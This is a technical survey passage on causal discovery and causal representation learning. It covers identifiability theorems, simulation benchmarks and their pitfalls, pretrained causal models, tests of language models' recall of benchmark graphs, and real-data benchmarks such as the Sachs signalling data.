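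*Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control* (Jahn, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee that holds at finite sample sizes. In one example, X₁ affects X₄ only through X₂ and X₃, and the effects cancel exactly. PC finds that X₁ and X₄ are independent without conditioning on anything, so it treats X₂ and X₃ as colliders and wrongly makes X₄ a cause of both. The paper's algorithm continues testing, finds that X₁ and X₄ are also independent given X₂ and X₃, and marks the directions as ambiguous. No method could do better with these data, because a graph with the colliders could have produced the same data with the right coefficients.

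For linear Gaussian models without hidden causes, Jahn and colleagues prove that the expected share of false discoveries is at most (Δ + 1)α + q, where Δ is the largest number of neighbours any variable has, α is the significance level, and q is the chance that a preliminary step misses a needed connection. If Δ = 3 and α and q are both 1%, the limit is 5%. The proof requires only a very weak form of faithfulness.

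The output can represent several graphs, and the guarantee applies only to the one with the fewest false discoveries. A false discovery is a dependence that the true graph rules out, so a reversed arrow need not count as one. If the true graph connects every pair of variables, it rules out no dependences, and an output with reversed arrows can have a false discovery rate of zero. The guarantee is therefore compatible with the theorem of Robins and colleagues, and an analyst who wants to predict the effect of an intervention still has no limit on the chance of getting the causal direction wrong.

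## Theorems on recovering hidden variables from raw measurements

In all the theorems so far, the analyst starts with a list of measured variables that belong in the causal graph. Often she has only raw measurements, such as the pixels of an image, the words of a text or the activity of thousands of genes. Causal representation learning tries to recover the variables behind such data as well as the arrows among them. In the usual model, a causal graph generates hidden variables Z = (Z₁, …, Z_d), and an unknown mixing function g turns them into the data:

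X = g(Z)

Most theorems assume that different values of Z always produce different data, so that X contains everything there is to know about Z.

Even then, the data cannot determine the names or units of the hidden variables. As *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) explains, researchers usually count recovery as successful if each learned variable is an invertible function of exactly one true variable. Under a weaker standard, each group of learned variables only has to match a group of true ones, and the variables within a group can be mixed to any degree.

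### Why passive data are not enough

Suppose that pictures of an object vary only in its size, Z₁, and its brightness, Z₂. Both are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and they are independent. Now define

U₁ = (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2,  U₂ = (Z₁ − Z₂)/√2

U₁ is high for large, bright objects and U₂ for large, dim ones. These variables are also independent Gaussians with variance 1, and size and brightness can be calculated from them. So a model with U₁ and U₂ as its hidden variables and an adjusted mixing function generates exactly the same pictures. The formulas rotate the original pair by 45 degrees, but any other angle would work too. The models differ in how they represent interventions. Making the object one unit larger changes only Z₁ in the first model, but changes both U₁ and U₂ by about 0.71 in the second.

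If the mixing is linear and the factors are independent and non-Gaussian, the Darmois–Skitovich theorem rules out such rotations. LiNGAM can find causal directions for the same reason. The problem returns when the mixing is nonlinear. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that for any set of independent continuous factors, infinitely many transformations mix every factor into every other without changing their joint distribution. For example, one can stretch each uniform factor until its distribution is Gaussian, rotate the factors together, and then undo the stretching.

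Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven data sets, using six methods meant to separate such factors. The random starting point and tuning settings affected the results more than the choice of method, and good models seemed impossible to identify without knowing the true factors. They noted that recovery could still work if a method's built-in assumptions matched how the data arose. Much later work has looked for such assumptions, or for additional kinds of data that would make recovery possible.

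Their theorem covers only independent factors. When the hidden variables may affect one another, the graph is also unknown. Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, point out that if all the equations and the mixing are linear, a model with no arrows among the hidden variables always fits the covariances in passive data. Nonlinear equations with additive noise can identify the graph when the variables are measured, but they help less when the variables are hidden. According to *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (2025), such equations identify only successive layers of the causal order under linear mixing and do not guarantee a unique answer under general nonlinear mixing.

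### One intervention per hidden variable

Intervening on the hidden variables can resolve the ambiguity, but one intervention may not be enough. Squires and colleagues give an example with two models, where e₁ and e₂ are independent noise terms with variance 1.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden variables | Z₂ = e₂, Z₁ = −Z₂ + e₁ | Z₂ = e₂, Z₁ = e₁ |
| Data | X₁ = −2Z₁ + 2Z₂, X₂ = 2Z₁ − Z₂ | X₁ = −2Z₁ + 4Z₂, X₂ = 2Z₁ − 3Z₂ |

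Substituting for Z₁ and Z₂ gives X₁ = −2e₁ + 4e₂ and X₂ = 2e₁ − 3e₂ in both models. An intervention that cuts the variance of e₂ to a quarter of its original value changes the data in the same way in both, so we can't use it to tell whether Z₂ affects Z₁. We can tell by instead replacing Z₁ with fresh noise of variance 1, because the variance of X₁ then falls from 20 to 8 in model A but stays at 20 in model B.

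Squires and colleagues prove that passive data plus one perfect intervention on each of d hidden variables are enough to recover the whole graph and the hidden variables, up to names and units. A perfect intervention removes all the arrows into its target but can leave the target random. The analyst does not need to know which variable each intervention targeted. In the worst case, all d interventions are necessary, one more than when the variables are measured directly.

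The proof compares the inverse covariance matrix of the data under each intervention with the one from passive data. If the intervention's target has no causes, the difference between the two matrices has rank one, so it involves a single direction in the data. Otherwise it has rank two. The algorithm therefore finds the variables with no causes first, sets their directions aside, and then looks for variables whose causes it has already found.

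Soft interventions provide less information than perfect ones. Suppose a hidden variable C affects another, E, through E = aC + noise. Let E′ = E + C, so that E′ = (a + 1)C + noise. Any soft intervention that changes a from 2 to 5 also changes a + 1 from 3 to 6, so a model containing E′ fits just as well as one containing E. A perfect intervention on E distinguishes the two models, provided the analyst knows it is perfect, because it makes E independent of C but leaves E′ dependent on C.

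The theorem also requires each intervention to target only one hidden variable. Squires and colleagues suggest applying their method to cells exposed to different small molecules, with the state of the cell as Z. Each molecule would then have to change a single mechanism inside the cell. Squires and colleagues do not expect all molecules to be this selective, and propose filtering out the ones that are not.

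*Equilibrium Causal Games* (2026) shows that in linear systems with feedback loops among the hidden variables, interventions must in general target all but at most one of these variables, and can leave one out only if it directly affects all the others.

### Fewer or less controlled environments

Researchers often have data from several environments, such as different laboratories or drug treatments, but have not designed a separate intervention for each hidden variable. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) prove in *Beyond identifiability* that, under linear mixing, the number of environments need only grow with the logarithm of the number of hidden variables if each environment intervenes on several of them at once. For every pair of hidden variables, one environment must target the first without the second, and another must target the second without the first. The same condition applies to measured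 variables that may have hidden common causes. Six environments are enough for 16 variables. The analyst also needs passive data but does not have to know which variables each environment targets.

The method works because fixing a hidden variable by intervention removes one direction in which the data can vary. With three hidden variables, if one environment fixes Z₁ and another fixes Z₂, the only direction of variation the two environments share is the one due to Z₃. Finding each variable's direction this way shows how that variable contributes to the measurements.

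This saving depends on strong conditions. The interventions must hold their targets constant, and the measurements must be noiseless. There must also be two sets of passive data, and the noise variance must change between them by a different ratio for each hidden variable. For finite samples, Lee and colleagues guarantee the right graph only if every arrow is strong enough. If arrow strength and other features of the system stay the same, doubling the number of hidden variables requires roughly four times as many observations. The guarantee does not assume faithfulness, but an analyst still has to judge whether a weak arrow might be present.

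Nonlinear mixing describes how a camera turns a scene into pixels better than linear mixing does. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) allows any smooth, invertible mixing and soft interventions on unknown groups of variables. It shows that the whole graph can be recovered if the hidden variables follow suitable equations with additive Gaussian noise and the environments differ in enough ways. For three hidden variables with an arrow between every pair, these conditions require more than ten environments.

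The hidden variables themselves remain partly mixed. A learned variable can combine the true variable with any of its direct causes that also directly affect everything the true variable affects. If the true variable affects nothing in the model, any of its direct causes can be mixed in. For example, if income directly affects health and health affects nothing in the model, the learned "health" may be a combination of health and income, like E′ above. The table compares this result with others that Ng and colleagues review.

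| Data | Mixing | What is recovered of the graph | What is recovered of each hidden variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One perfect intervention per hidden variable, linear equations | Linear | All arrows | The variable, up to its name and units |
| One soft intervention per hidden variable, linear equations | Linear | Which variables affect which, directly or through others | A mixture with variables that affect it |
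| Varied environments, additive Gaussian noise | Nonlinear | All arrows | A mixture with some of its direct causes |
| Varied environments, unrestricted equations | Nonlinear | Lines without directions, including extra lines between causes of a shared effect | A mixture with some of its neighbours |

Fewer environments can be enough under other assumptions about how they differ. Duffy, Fredriksson and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised learning of physical concepts via causal representation learning*, prove that r + 2 environments can identify r hidden quantities, up to order, scale and shift. Each environment must have a bell-shaped weighting over the values of the quantities, and the weightings must vary enough in both which values they favour and how strongly they favour them. The theorem does not recover any arrows among the quantities.

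Duffy and colleagues tested the method on simulated trajectories of a damped spring, in which the hidden variables were the spring's stiffness and damping. The learned variables had an average correlation of 0.90 with the true ones in the environments that favoured particular values, and 0.71 in the background distribution. The 0.90 correlation is easier to achieve, because recognising which environment a trajectory came from would be enough to produce a high score. More generally, *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) found that every metric it examined for the recovery of hidden variables fails in at least one common setting.

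An AI system that acts can create its own variation. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) proves that models that learn to predict how an action will change a hidden state can recover the separate variables in that state if different actions change the variables' mechanisms in sufficiently diverse ways. A large number of actions doesn't guarantee that they will recover the variables. For example, if every action moved two of a robot's joints in the same way, the data might not show that the joints were separate.

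### Measurements with a single hidden cause

Passive data can be enough if some measurements depend on only one hidden variable. This condition excludes most rotations, because a rotated model would usually make those measurements depend on several hidden variables. Measurements of this kind also leave traces in the covariances. Ni gives the example of four measurements, each equal to a weight times the same hidden variable H plus independent noise. If cᵢⱼ is the covariance of measurements i and j, then

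c₁₂c₃₄ = c₁₃c₂₄

If four measurements depend linearly on one hidden variable and their errors are independent, then C₁₂ × C₃₄ = C₁₃ × C₂₄, where C₁₂ is the covariance of the first and second measurements, and so on. This equation is called a tetrad constraint. Suppose the measurements are answers to four questions about anxiety, with weights 1, 2, 3 and 4, and anxiety has variance 1. Both products are then 24 (2 × 12 and 3 × 8). If similar wording in the first two questions adds 1 to their covariance, the left side becomes 36 (3 × 12) and the equation fails. Testing the four answers for independence would not reveal this, because they are all correlated either way.

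Li and Liu (2025), in *Efficient and Trustworthy Causal Discovery with Latent Variables and Complex Relations*, use a related condition to recover whole graphs from passive data when the equations are linear and the noise is non-Gaussian. A variable X is a "pure child" of Y if Y is the only direct cause of X and no descendant of X has more than one direct cause. Each hidden variable must have at least two pure children, which may themselves be hidden, and must be connected to at least three variables.

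In one of their examples, advertising affects consumer interest, which nobody measures. Interest affects both product views and sales, and views also affect sales. Interest has no pure children in this graph, because sales have two direct causes and views affect sales. Adding two survey questions whose answers depend only on interest would satisfy the condition.

The algorithm first looks for pairs of variables that have the same hidden cause and no other, replaces them with that cause, and repeats the search at the next level up. Once it has found all the hidden variables, it works downwards from those that have no causes to find the remaining arrows. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of variables, while an earlier algorithm for the same kind of graph took exponential time. Li and Liu also prove that if the pure-children condition fails, the algorithm reports an error instead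 of returning a wrong graph. Few causal discovery algorithms have this safeguard, but the proof relies on linear equations and non-Gaussian noise.

*Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) uses a similar condition for discrete hidden variables. Identification is guaranteed if each hidden variable has two measurements that depend on it alone, which the paper argues is easier to satisfy when there are many measurements. Ni describes a nonlinear version for hierarchies in which each hidden variable has at least two pure children and siblings do not affect one another. These conditions suit questionnaires in which each question is meant to measure one trait, although answers may also reflect mood or a wish to look good. They are a poor fit for raw images, because lighting, position and shape can all affect the same pixel.

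### Recovering only what a task needs

Some tasks don't require separating all the hidden variables. If a crop's yield depends on two soil properties only through their sum, a farmer who wants to raise the yield can treat the sum as one variable. Yan, Acartürk and Tajer (2025), in *Reward-oriented Causal Representation Learning*, propose learning hidden variables only in the detail needed to choose the best intervention. Their algorithm for linear systems tries interventions one after another and learns the parts of the graph that affect the choice.

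Yan and colleagues measure their algorithm's performance by regret, the total reward lost compared with always using the best intervention. After T trials, regret grows roughly in proportion to T^(2/3), so halving the average loss per trial takes about eight times as many trials. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better. The approach takes the reward as given, so it cannot be used to discover what the reward should be. A representation learned for one reward may also be too coarse for another.

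Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, propose a score for whether a learned representation is adequate for a particular causal task, and test it on simulations and ecological video. This score is more directly relevant to practical use than a measure of closeness to the true hidden variables, but a representation that scores well on one task may not suit others.

### Interventions on totals

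Even a variable that researchers can measure precisely may be a poor choice for a causal graph. Spirtes and Scheines illustrate this with total cholesterol in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004). In their hypothetical example, LDL cholesterol causes heart disease and HDL cholesterol prevents it, but researchers measure only the total. Total cholesterol is low if both kinds are low, medium if exactly one is high, and high if both are.

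| HDL | LDL | Total | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

HDL is high in 20% of people and LDL in 40%, independently, so the risk in the whole population is about 48%. Setting everyone's total to medium could lower the risk to 10% or raise it to 80%, depending on which kind of cholesterol is high, so do(Total = medium) has no single effect. Passive data don't provide one either, because the risk of about 61% among people whose total is already medium only reflects how common each combination of HDL and LDL is among them.

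A randomised trial would not reveal the problem. A trial of a drug that produced high HDL and low LDL would measure a risk of 10%, with no sign that another drug could produce the same total with a risk of 80%. Spirtes and Scheines suggest that such ambiguities may explain why some experiments fail to replicate.

Measuring a variable that depends on only one of the parts can show that the total is missing information about the risk. In the example, high HDL also raises the risk of another disease, Disease 1, from 20% to 90%. Among people with medium total cholesterol, about 36% of those with Disease 1 have heart disease, compared with 77% of those without it. If both ways of reaching a medium total carried the same risk of heart disease, this difference would disappear and the effect on heart disease would be unambiguous. The faithfulness assumption rules out that case, because the independence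 comes from two risks being equal and not from the shape of the graph. Spirtes and Scheines therefore modify the assumption to allow it.

Ignoring the ambiguity can also lead to the false conclusion that a variable has no effect. Suppose the measured variables are total cholesterol, heart disease, Disease 1, which depends on HDL, and Disease 2, which depends on LDL. The two diseases are independent of each other, but both are correlated with total cholesterol. A standard algorithm classifies the total as a collider, which implies that changing it would not affect Disease 1. Yet a drug that raised the total by raising HDL would make Disease 1 far more common. When Spirtes and Scheines allow for ambiguous interventions, the result for this effect is "can't tell".

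The same ambiguity arises when a method recovers hidden variables only as mixtures. If the method returns E + C instead of E, raising the learned variable by one unit could mean raising E by one unit, raising C by one unit, or raising each by half a unit. These changes would have different effects on anything that depends on E alone.

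## Tests on simulated data

The theorems limit what any method can recover. Experiments measure how close a working program comes to those limits with, say, 1,000 rows of data. Researchers rarely know the true causal graph of a real system, so most of these experiments use artificial systems.

### How the tests work

A typical test has four steps.

1. Draw a random graph. In an Erdős–Rényi graph, the most common kind, every pair of variables has the same chance of getting an arrow.
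2. Give each variable an equation with random coefficients and noise, and generate data from the equations.
3. Run the algorithm on the data alone.
4. Compare its output with the true graph.

The usual measure of error is the structural Hamming distance, the number of arrows that someone would have to add, delete or reverse to turn the algorithm's output into the true graph. If the truth is X → Y → W and the algorithm returns X → Y ← W together with X → W, the distance is 2, because W → Y needs reversing and X → W needs deleting.

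This measure can favour algorithms that report few arrows. Suppose the true graph has 10 arrows. An algorithm that finds 6 of them and adds 7 false ones has a distance of 11, while an empty graph has a distance of only 10. Many researchers therefore also report the F1 score, which combines the share of reported arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows that the algorithm found. The score runs from 0 to 1, and in this example it is 0.52 for the algorithm and 0 for the empty graph.

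A simulation can show how well a method works when its assumptions hold and when the researcher breaks them on purpose, but not whether real systems resemble the simulated ones.

### Variances that reveal the causal order

In the background example, sorting the variables by variance gave the causal order. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) measures how common this is. Its measure, "varsortability", is the share of causal paths that run from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one. A value of 1 means sorting by variance recovers the causal order, and 0.5 means the variances contain no information about it.

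Varsortability averaged above 0.94 in data simulated with common settings (coefficients between 0.5 and 2 in absolute value, noise standard deviations between 0.5 and 2). Each variable receives variance from all the variables upstream of it, and two thirds of the coefficients are larger than 1 in absolute value, so they amplify that variance.

Reisach and colleagues wrote a deliberately naive program that sorts the variables by variance and regresses each one on those before it. On graphs of 10, 30 and 50 variables, with 1,000 observations each, it performed as well as NOTEARS and GOLEM, two advanced methods based on numerical optimisation. When the researchers rescaled every variable to a variance of 1, the naive program did no better than a random ordering. NOTEARS and the version of GOLEM that assumes equal noise variances also performed far worse, and the optimisation methods failed to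 recover even the equivalence class. Rescaling does not affect PC or DirectLiNGAM, which do not use the variables' scale.

Variance is legitimate evidence of causal direction if the noise variances are equal in the units used, but the programs performed well on data where they were not. Reisach and colleagues suggest that the optimisers' first steps explain this performance. Starting from an empty graph, an optimiser reduces its error most by adding arrows into high-variance variables, and in these simulations such arrows usually point in the causal direction.

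Rescaling leaves some clues to the direction of the arrows. In the background example, the correlation is 0.89 between X and Y and 0.99 between Y and W, whatever the units. Correlations tend to rise along a simulated chain because inherited variance accumulates while the new noise stays about the same size. Guessing that the arrows point towards the stronger correlations is therefore more accurate than chance, even though the chain and its reverse are Markov equivalent. This works only because the simulator draws all its coefficients and noise terms from the same distributions.

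### Neural methods and near-cancellations

Neural networks can fit curved relationships without the analyst choosing the shape of the curve. *Since Faithfulness Fails* (Olko, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) tests four discovery methods that use neural networks. Olko and colleagues tuned each method's settings and ran all four on the same data, which satisfied the methods' assumptions. The table gives the average distance from the true equivalence class over 30 graphs of each size, with the F1 score in brackets. The smallest graphs were also the sparsest.

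| Method | 5 variables | 10 variables | 30 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCDI | 5.7 (0.60) | 16.9 (0.52) | 45.9 (0.73) |
| BayesDAG | 3.9 (0.78) | 18.3 (0.56) | 51.7 (0.59) |
| DiBS | 2.6 (0.85) | 16.9 (0.61) | 68.0 (0.23) |
| SDCD | 5.4 (0.60) | 20.9 (0.54) | 62.8 (0.55) |

Olko and colleagues conclude that every method gets more than half the edges wrong. This is hard to reconcile with DiBS's score of 0.85 on five variables, but it fits the ten-variable results better. More data helped little. On ten-variable graphs, with samples ranging from 20 to 8,000 observations, DCDI stopped improving at about 250 observations and DiBS at about 800.

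These errors could come from a poor search through the possible graphs or from too little data. To separate the two, Olko and colleagues built a method that scores every possible loop-free graph instead of searching among them, which makes it too slow for practical use. They generated 90 five-variable data sets from small random neural networks and fitted networks of the same design. The method found the right equivalence class for 6 of the 90 data sets when each had 80 observations, 26 with 250, 34 with 2,500 and 35 with 8,000. With 8,000 observations, almost a quarter of the edges were still wrong on average.

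The larger samples did rule out many wrong graphs. With 800 observations from each of ten further systems, an average of 45.5 wrong graphs scored significantly better than the best correct graph, but with 8,000 observations only 1.3 did. The remaining errors fit the theory of near-cancellations. For each data set, Olko and colleagues estimated λ, the size that every real dependence exceeds under strong faithfulness. The estimate was about 0.2 for systems that the method recovered from 20 observations, and below 0.05 for all those that needed 8,000.

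The four practical methods also made more errors when λ was small, with a rank correlation of −0.46 across 90 ten-variable systems. Density may explain part of this correlation, since denser graphs tend to have a smaller λ and more arrows to get wrong. The experiments used only observational data and random (Erdős–Rényi) graphs. Real systems might have fewer near-cancellations than random graphs, though Olko and colleagues think this unlikely for large graphs.

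### Bayesian methods with a hidden cause

A Bayesian method gives each graph a probability instead of choosing one, so it might be expected to become less certain when its assumptions fail. Ghosh, Renooij and Kononova (2026), in *How Does Bayesian Causal Discovery Fail?*, tested this for linear Gaussian systems in which a hidden variable affects two measured variables that have no arrow between them. The method considers only graphs without hidden variables, so it can explain the extra correlation only by adding a false arrow. For large samples of N observations, it prefers to do so once the partial correlation exceeds about

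√(ln N / N)

This threshold is 0.21 for 100 observations, 0.04 for 5,000 and 0.004 for a million, so with more data, a weaker hidden cause can produce a false arrow.

A hidden variable can make the method confidently wrong or visibly uncertain, depending on the nearby arrows. Suppose the true graph is X → Y ← Z. With no hidden variable, the method can infer both directions from the collider at Y, and it gives X → Y a probability of nearly 1. If a hidden variable affects both X and Z, the method also connects X and Z, so every pair is connected and there is no unshielded collider. Six graphs then fit equally well, and the probability of X → Y falls to one half.

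If we add a fourth variable V with V → X but leave out the hidden cause, the data do not determine the direction between V and X, so V → X has a probability of one half. With the hidden cause, the method adds the false arrow Z → X, which creates a collider V → X ← Z. Only one graph with this pattern fits, so the method gives a probability near one to both V → X, which is true, and Z → X, which is false.

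Ghosh and colleagues checked these predictions on five-variable graphs with 5,000 observations, using 200 data sets for each of four cases. They calculated the probability of every graph exactly, so a faulty approximation could not explain the errors. The hidden variable produced a correlation of about 0.39, well above the threshold, between the noise terms of the two variables it affected.

| Colliders near the affected pair | Average probability of true arrows, without → with hidden cause | Probability of the false arrow, without → with hidden cause |
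|---|---|---|
| Present, and the false arrow can leave as many or more | 0.85 → 0.87 | 0.02 → 0.83 |
| Present, and the false arrow reduces their number | 0.85 → 0.62 | 0.08 → 0.61 |
| Absent, and the false arrow can create one | 0.54 → 0.70 | 0.02 → 0.89 |
| Absent, and the false arrow cannot create one | 0.57 → 0.59 | 0.03 → 0.69 |

Ghosh and colleagues call the first and third cases silent failures, because the method is confidently wrong and its output gives no warning. They call the other two noisy, because the low probabilities of the true arrows should make an analyst cautious. But that warning is weak, because in the last row the true arrows have low probabilities with or without the hidden cause, and the false arrow is more probable than the average true one. In the three-variable example, the method is unsure which way the arrow between X and Z points, but almost sure that there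 is one, which is what it should doubt.

A Bayesian method can avoid this failure by including hidden causes in its model, but it needs other assumptions. *Bayesian Causal Discovery with Cycles and Latent Confounders* (Jin, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the arrows among measured variables are identifiable in linear systems if the hidden causes are Gaussian and the other noise is not. The proof allows feedback loops if the loops are stable and share no variables. Jin, Lang and colleagues defend the Gaussian assumption by arguing that a hidden cause sums up many small unmeasured influences. The assumption is less plausible when the hidden cause is a single yes/no trait, such as carrying a particular gene.

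### How simulators add hidden causes

Tests of methods that allow hidden causes are informative only if the simulated hidden causes are varied enough. Sun, Markham and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing pitfalls in implicit unobserved confounding synthesis*, argue that common simulators leave out many possibilities. Instead of generating a hidden variable, these simulators make the noise terms of the measured variables correlated. To keep the covariances mathematically valid, a widely used recipe sets the variance of each noise term to

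1 + the sum of the absolute values of its covariances with the others

This prevents a hidden cause from having a strong influence on many variables at once. If the noise terms of k variables all have covariance c with one another, each has variance 1 + (k − 1)c, so their correlation is

c / (1 + (k − 1)c)

The correlation stays below 1/(k − 1) however large c is. With 11 variables, it can't reach 0.1, whereas a real hidden cause could push it close to 1.

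Some simulators also add a hidden common cause to two variables only if neither affects the other, even indirectly. That leaves out cases like the earlier smoking example, where smoking affects disease and a hidden variable affects both. A method could score well on such a benchmark without having to separate a real effect from confounding.

Common simulators also give hidden variables no causes. This probably matters less, because the theorems on experiments show how to replace a hidden variable that has causes with one that has none by adding arrows between measured variables.

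Sun and colleagues propose generating a graph of the whole system and then hiding some of its variables, including ones in the middle of the causal order. A program then works out which graph an ideal algorithm should return from the remaining variables. They prove that this procedure can generate every model that the older recipes can, as well as the models those recipes leave out.

### Models pretrained on simulated systems

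Simulators can also supply training data. In *FoundCause*, Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) trained a neural network with 139 million parameters on artificial data sets with known causal graphs. Training ran for 300 rounds, each using about 15,000 data sets, most of them new. Given a new data set, the network outputs a probability for every possible arrow and, separately, a probability that each pair of variables shares a hidden cause.

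On 14 real and partly simulated benchmarks, FoundCause had the best average F1 score for arrows, 0.531, narrowly ahead of GRaSP, a classical search method, which scored 0.516. Hidden causes were harder to find. The next table gives F1 scores for identifying pairs of variables that share a hidden cause, for FoundCause, the classical FCI algorithm and another pretrained model, CDFM.

| Test systems | FoundCause | FCI | CDFM |
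|---|---|---|---|
| Generated by FoundCause's own training simulator | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Five benchmark networks, with variables that have several effects hidden | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| All 14 benchmarks, with a random 15% of variables hidden | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

FoundCause leads most clearly on systems like those it was trained on, but its score is low even there. When Blöbaum and colleagues retrained the network without the part that detects hidden causes, its average F1 score for arrows rose from 0.531 to 0.571. They trained each version only once, so the difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign that detecting hidden causes helped the network find arrows.

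The training simulator avoids some of the restrictions that Sun and colleagues criticise. It hides variables from a larger graph, and a pair can have both an arrow and a hidden common cause. But it still makes several assumptions about the world:

- Apart from a few data sets that mix two populations, the graphs have no feedback loops.
- Most large graphs are sparse.
- For systems of more than two variables, the simulator normally hides at most 30% as many variables as it leaves visible.
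- A pair with a hidden common cause usually loses that label if its correlation is below 0.1.

The last rule trains the network to miss hidden causes whose influence nearly cancels a causal effect. In the smoking example, a strong effect and a strong hidden cause left a correlation of only 0.01. The simulator would keep the arrow for that pair but record no hidden cause.

Blöbaum and colleagues acknowledge that pretrained models have the same identification limits as other methods, with the training data acting as a prior. In the linear Gaussian chain with a hidden common cause of X and Y, the data are consistent with any effect of X on W. The probability a pretrained model gives to the arrow X → Y in that case must depend on how often its simulator produced each possibility.

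Pretraining also makes benchmark scores harder to interpret, since the test systems may resemble the training systems or even come from the same simulator. *CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with 1,200 simulated systems, of which 1,000 are random, 100 are modelled on everyday operational processes and 100 are built from scientific formulas. Li and colleagues initially released only half of each group so that developers could not train on the rest. No method led on every type of system, and methods that did well on the random systems did not reliably do well on the others. Extra samples and interventions also helped some methods more than others, so a single average score hides much of the difference between methods.

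### Language models as sources of graphs

A language model can propose a causal graph from the variable names alone. It might succeed without inferring causes from data, either by reproducing a benchmark it has memorised or by using general knowledge, such as the fact that smoking causes cancer.

Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, tested whether models such as GPT-4 had memorised benchmark causal graphs. When given only the name of Alarm, a 37-variable hospital monitoring network, the model listed its variables with an F1 score of 1.00, which is hard to explain except by memory. When given the variables but no arrows, it reconstructed three small benchmark graphs perfectly, but scored only 0.36 to 0.49 on Alarm and two other larger graphs. It scored 0 on the same test with four graphs that experts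 had published more recently.

A method that questions a language model about causes step by step scored 0.54 on one of the recent graphs, which concerns Alzheimer's disease, and 0.93 on Asia, a small benchmark about lung disease. The memory test had found no recall of the Alzheimer's arrows, so the 0.54 probably reflects general medical knowledge. When Srivastava and colleagues gave the PC algorithm data and the model's graph as a starting assumption, the score rose to 0.67. The "true" Alzheimer's graph consists of arrows that at least two of five experts endorsed, so scores on it measure agreement with experts.

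Later checks suggest that memorisation varies widely between benchmarks. In *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-5-nano reproduced the Asia network almost perfectly but showed little or no memory of four other networks. *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution between LLM-Based and Data-Driven Causal Discovery* (2026) reports that models recalled the variable names of Sachs, a protein-signalling data set, far better than those of five other benchmarks. It bases its main conclusions on those five.

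Some evidence suggests that memorised graphs do not explain all the good results. *DMCD* (2026), which combines a language model with statistical tests, found no sign that its performance came from memorised graphs, but noted that variable names alone may contain strong hints. In *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026), combining a language model with data produced no larger gains on benchmarks that the model could identify than on others. This check relied on another language model's ratings, so it is suggestive at best.

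In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) asked 12 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) whether one variable directly causes another, for every ordered pair in six benchmark graphs. The models received names or descriptions but no data, so they had to rely on general knowledge, and they usually proposed far too many arrows. They wrongly reported a direct effect for 40% of pairs with only an indirect effect, 36% of pairs in which the effect runs the other way, and 28% of other unconnected pairs. For the indirect and reversed pairs, the models stated at least 80% confidence in more than four fifths of their wrong answers.

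The five larger models had an average F1 score of 0.68 on a version of Asia, the only graph that any of the models appeared to have memorised. Their average was 0.40 on a COVID graph and 0.03 on a medical network of 186 variables with code-like names. Agreement between models, or between answers to differently worded questions, seemed a better guide to correctness than stated confidence, though the difference was not statistically significant. Kumar and colleagues only tested models with at most 72 billion parameters, so the strongest current systems may do better.

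Testing whether a language model can infer causes from data requires removing the variables' meaningful names. Srivastava and colleagues cite benchmarks that contain no domain knowledge, on which earlier models failed to infer causal relations reliably. Better models may improve on these results, but they cannot exceed the limits of identification. Knowing that X is smoking and Y is lung cancer can determine the direction of a line that PC leaves undirected, but if the columns are labelled only X and Y, a language model has no more information about the direction than PC does.

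## Tests on real systems with known causes

Tests on real data are rare because researchers seldom know the true causal graph unless someone has already intervened on the system. Faller, Vankadara and colleagues (2024) note in *Self-Compatibility* that the necessary experiments can be expensive, unethical or infeasible. Some are not well defined, such as setting total cholesterol without specifying which kind to change. When researchers do know the true graph, it is usually either obvious or easy to find by experiment.

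### Two early benchmarks

The Tübingen cause–effect pairs, which Joris Mooij and colleagues described in 2016, are 100 pairs of variables from 37 real data sets. An algorithm receives two columns of numbers and has to decide which is the cause. The builders used general knowledge to determine the true direction. For example, a weather station's altitude affects its average temperature, but not the reverse. One of the best methods, based on nonlinear equations with additive noise, got 63% of the pairs right, plus or minus 10 percentage points, compared with 50% for guessing. Mooij and colleagues concluded that they would need more pairs to get a statistically significant result. The benchmark also had to leave out pairs whose direction is disputed, which are the ones researchers most need help with. In several pairs the cause is age, which nothing else in the data could affect.

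In 2005, Karen Sachs and colleagues published measurements of 11 signalling molecules in thousands of individual human immune cells. As Ni notes, they also perturbed the cells with chemicals that activate or inhibit particular molecules. Their algorithm returned a graph with 17 arrows, most of which biologists had already reported, and the data became a standard test for later algorithms.

The accepted graph is less certain than that history suggests. It comes largely from the biological literature, and later papers have scored algorithms against at least two versions, one with 17 arrows and one with 20. It has no loops, although biologists know of feedback in these pathways. A single graph may also be the wrong target. *Context Specificity in Causal Signaling Networks Revealed by Phosphoprotein Profiling* measured how signalling proteins respond to inhibitors in cells with different backgrounds,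 and found that the causal network depends on the background, so an arrow that biologists established in one kind of cell may be absent in another.

Faller and colleagues report that all the more recent algorithms they tried on these data performed poorly compared with their results in simulation. Some of the results counted as errors may be correct, since there are doubts about the graph.

### Knocking down genes one at a time

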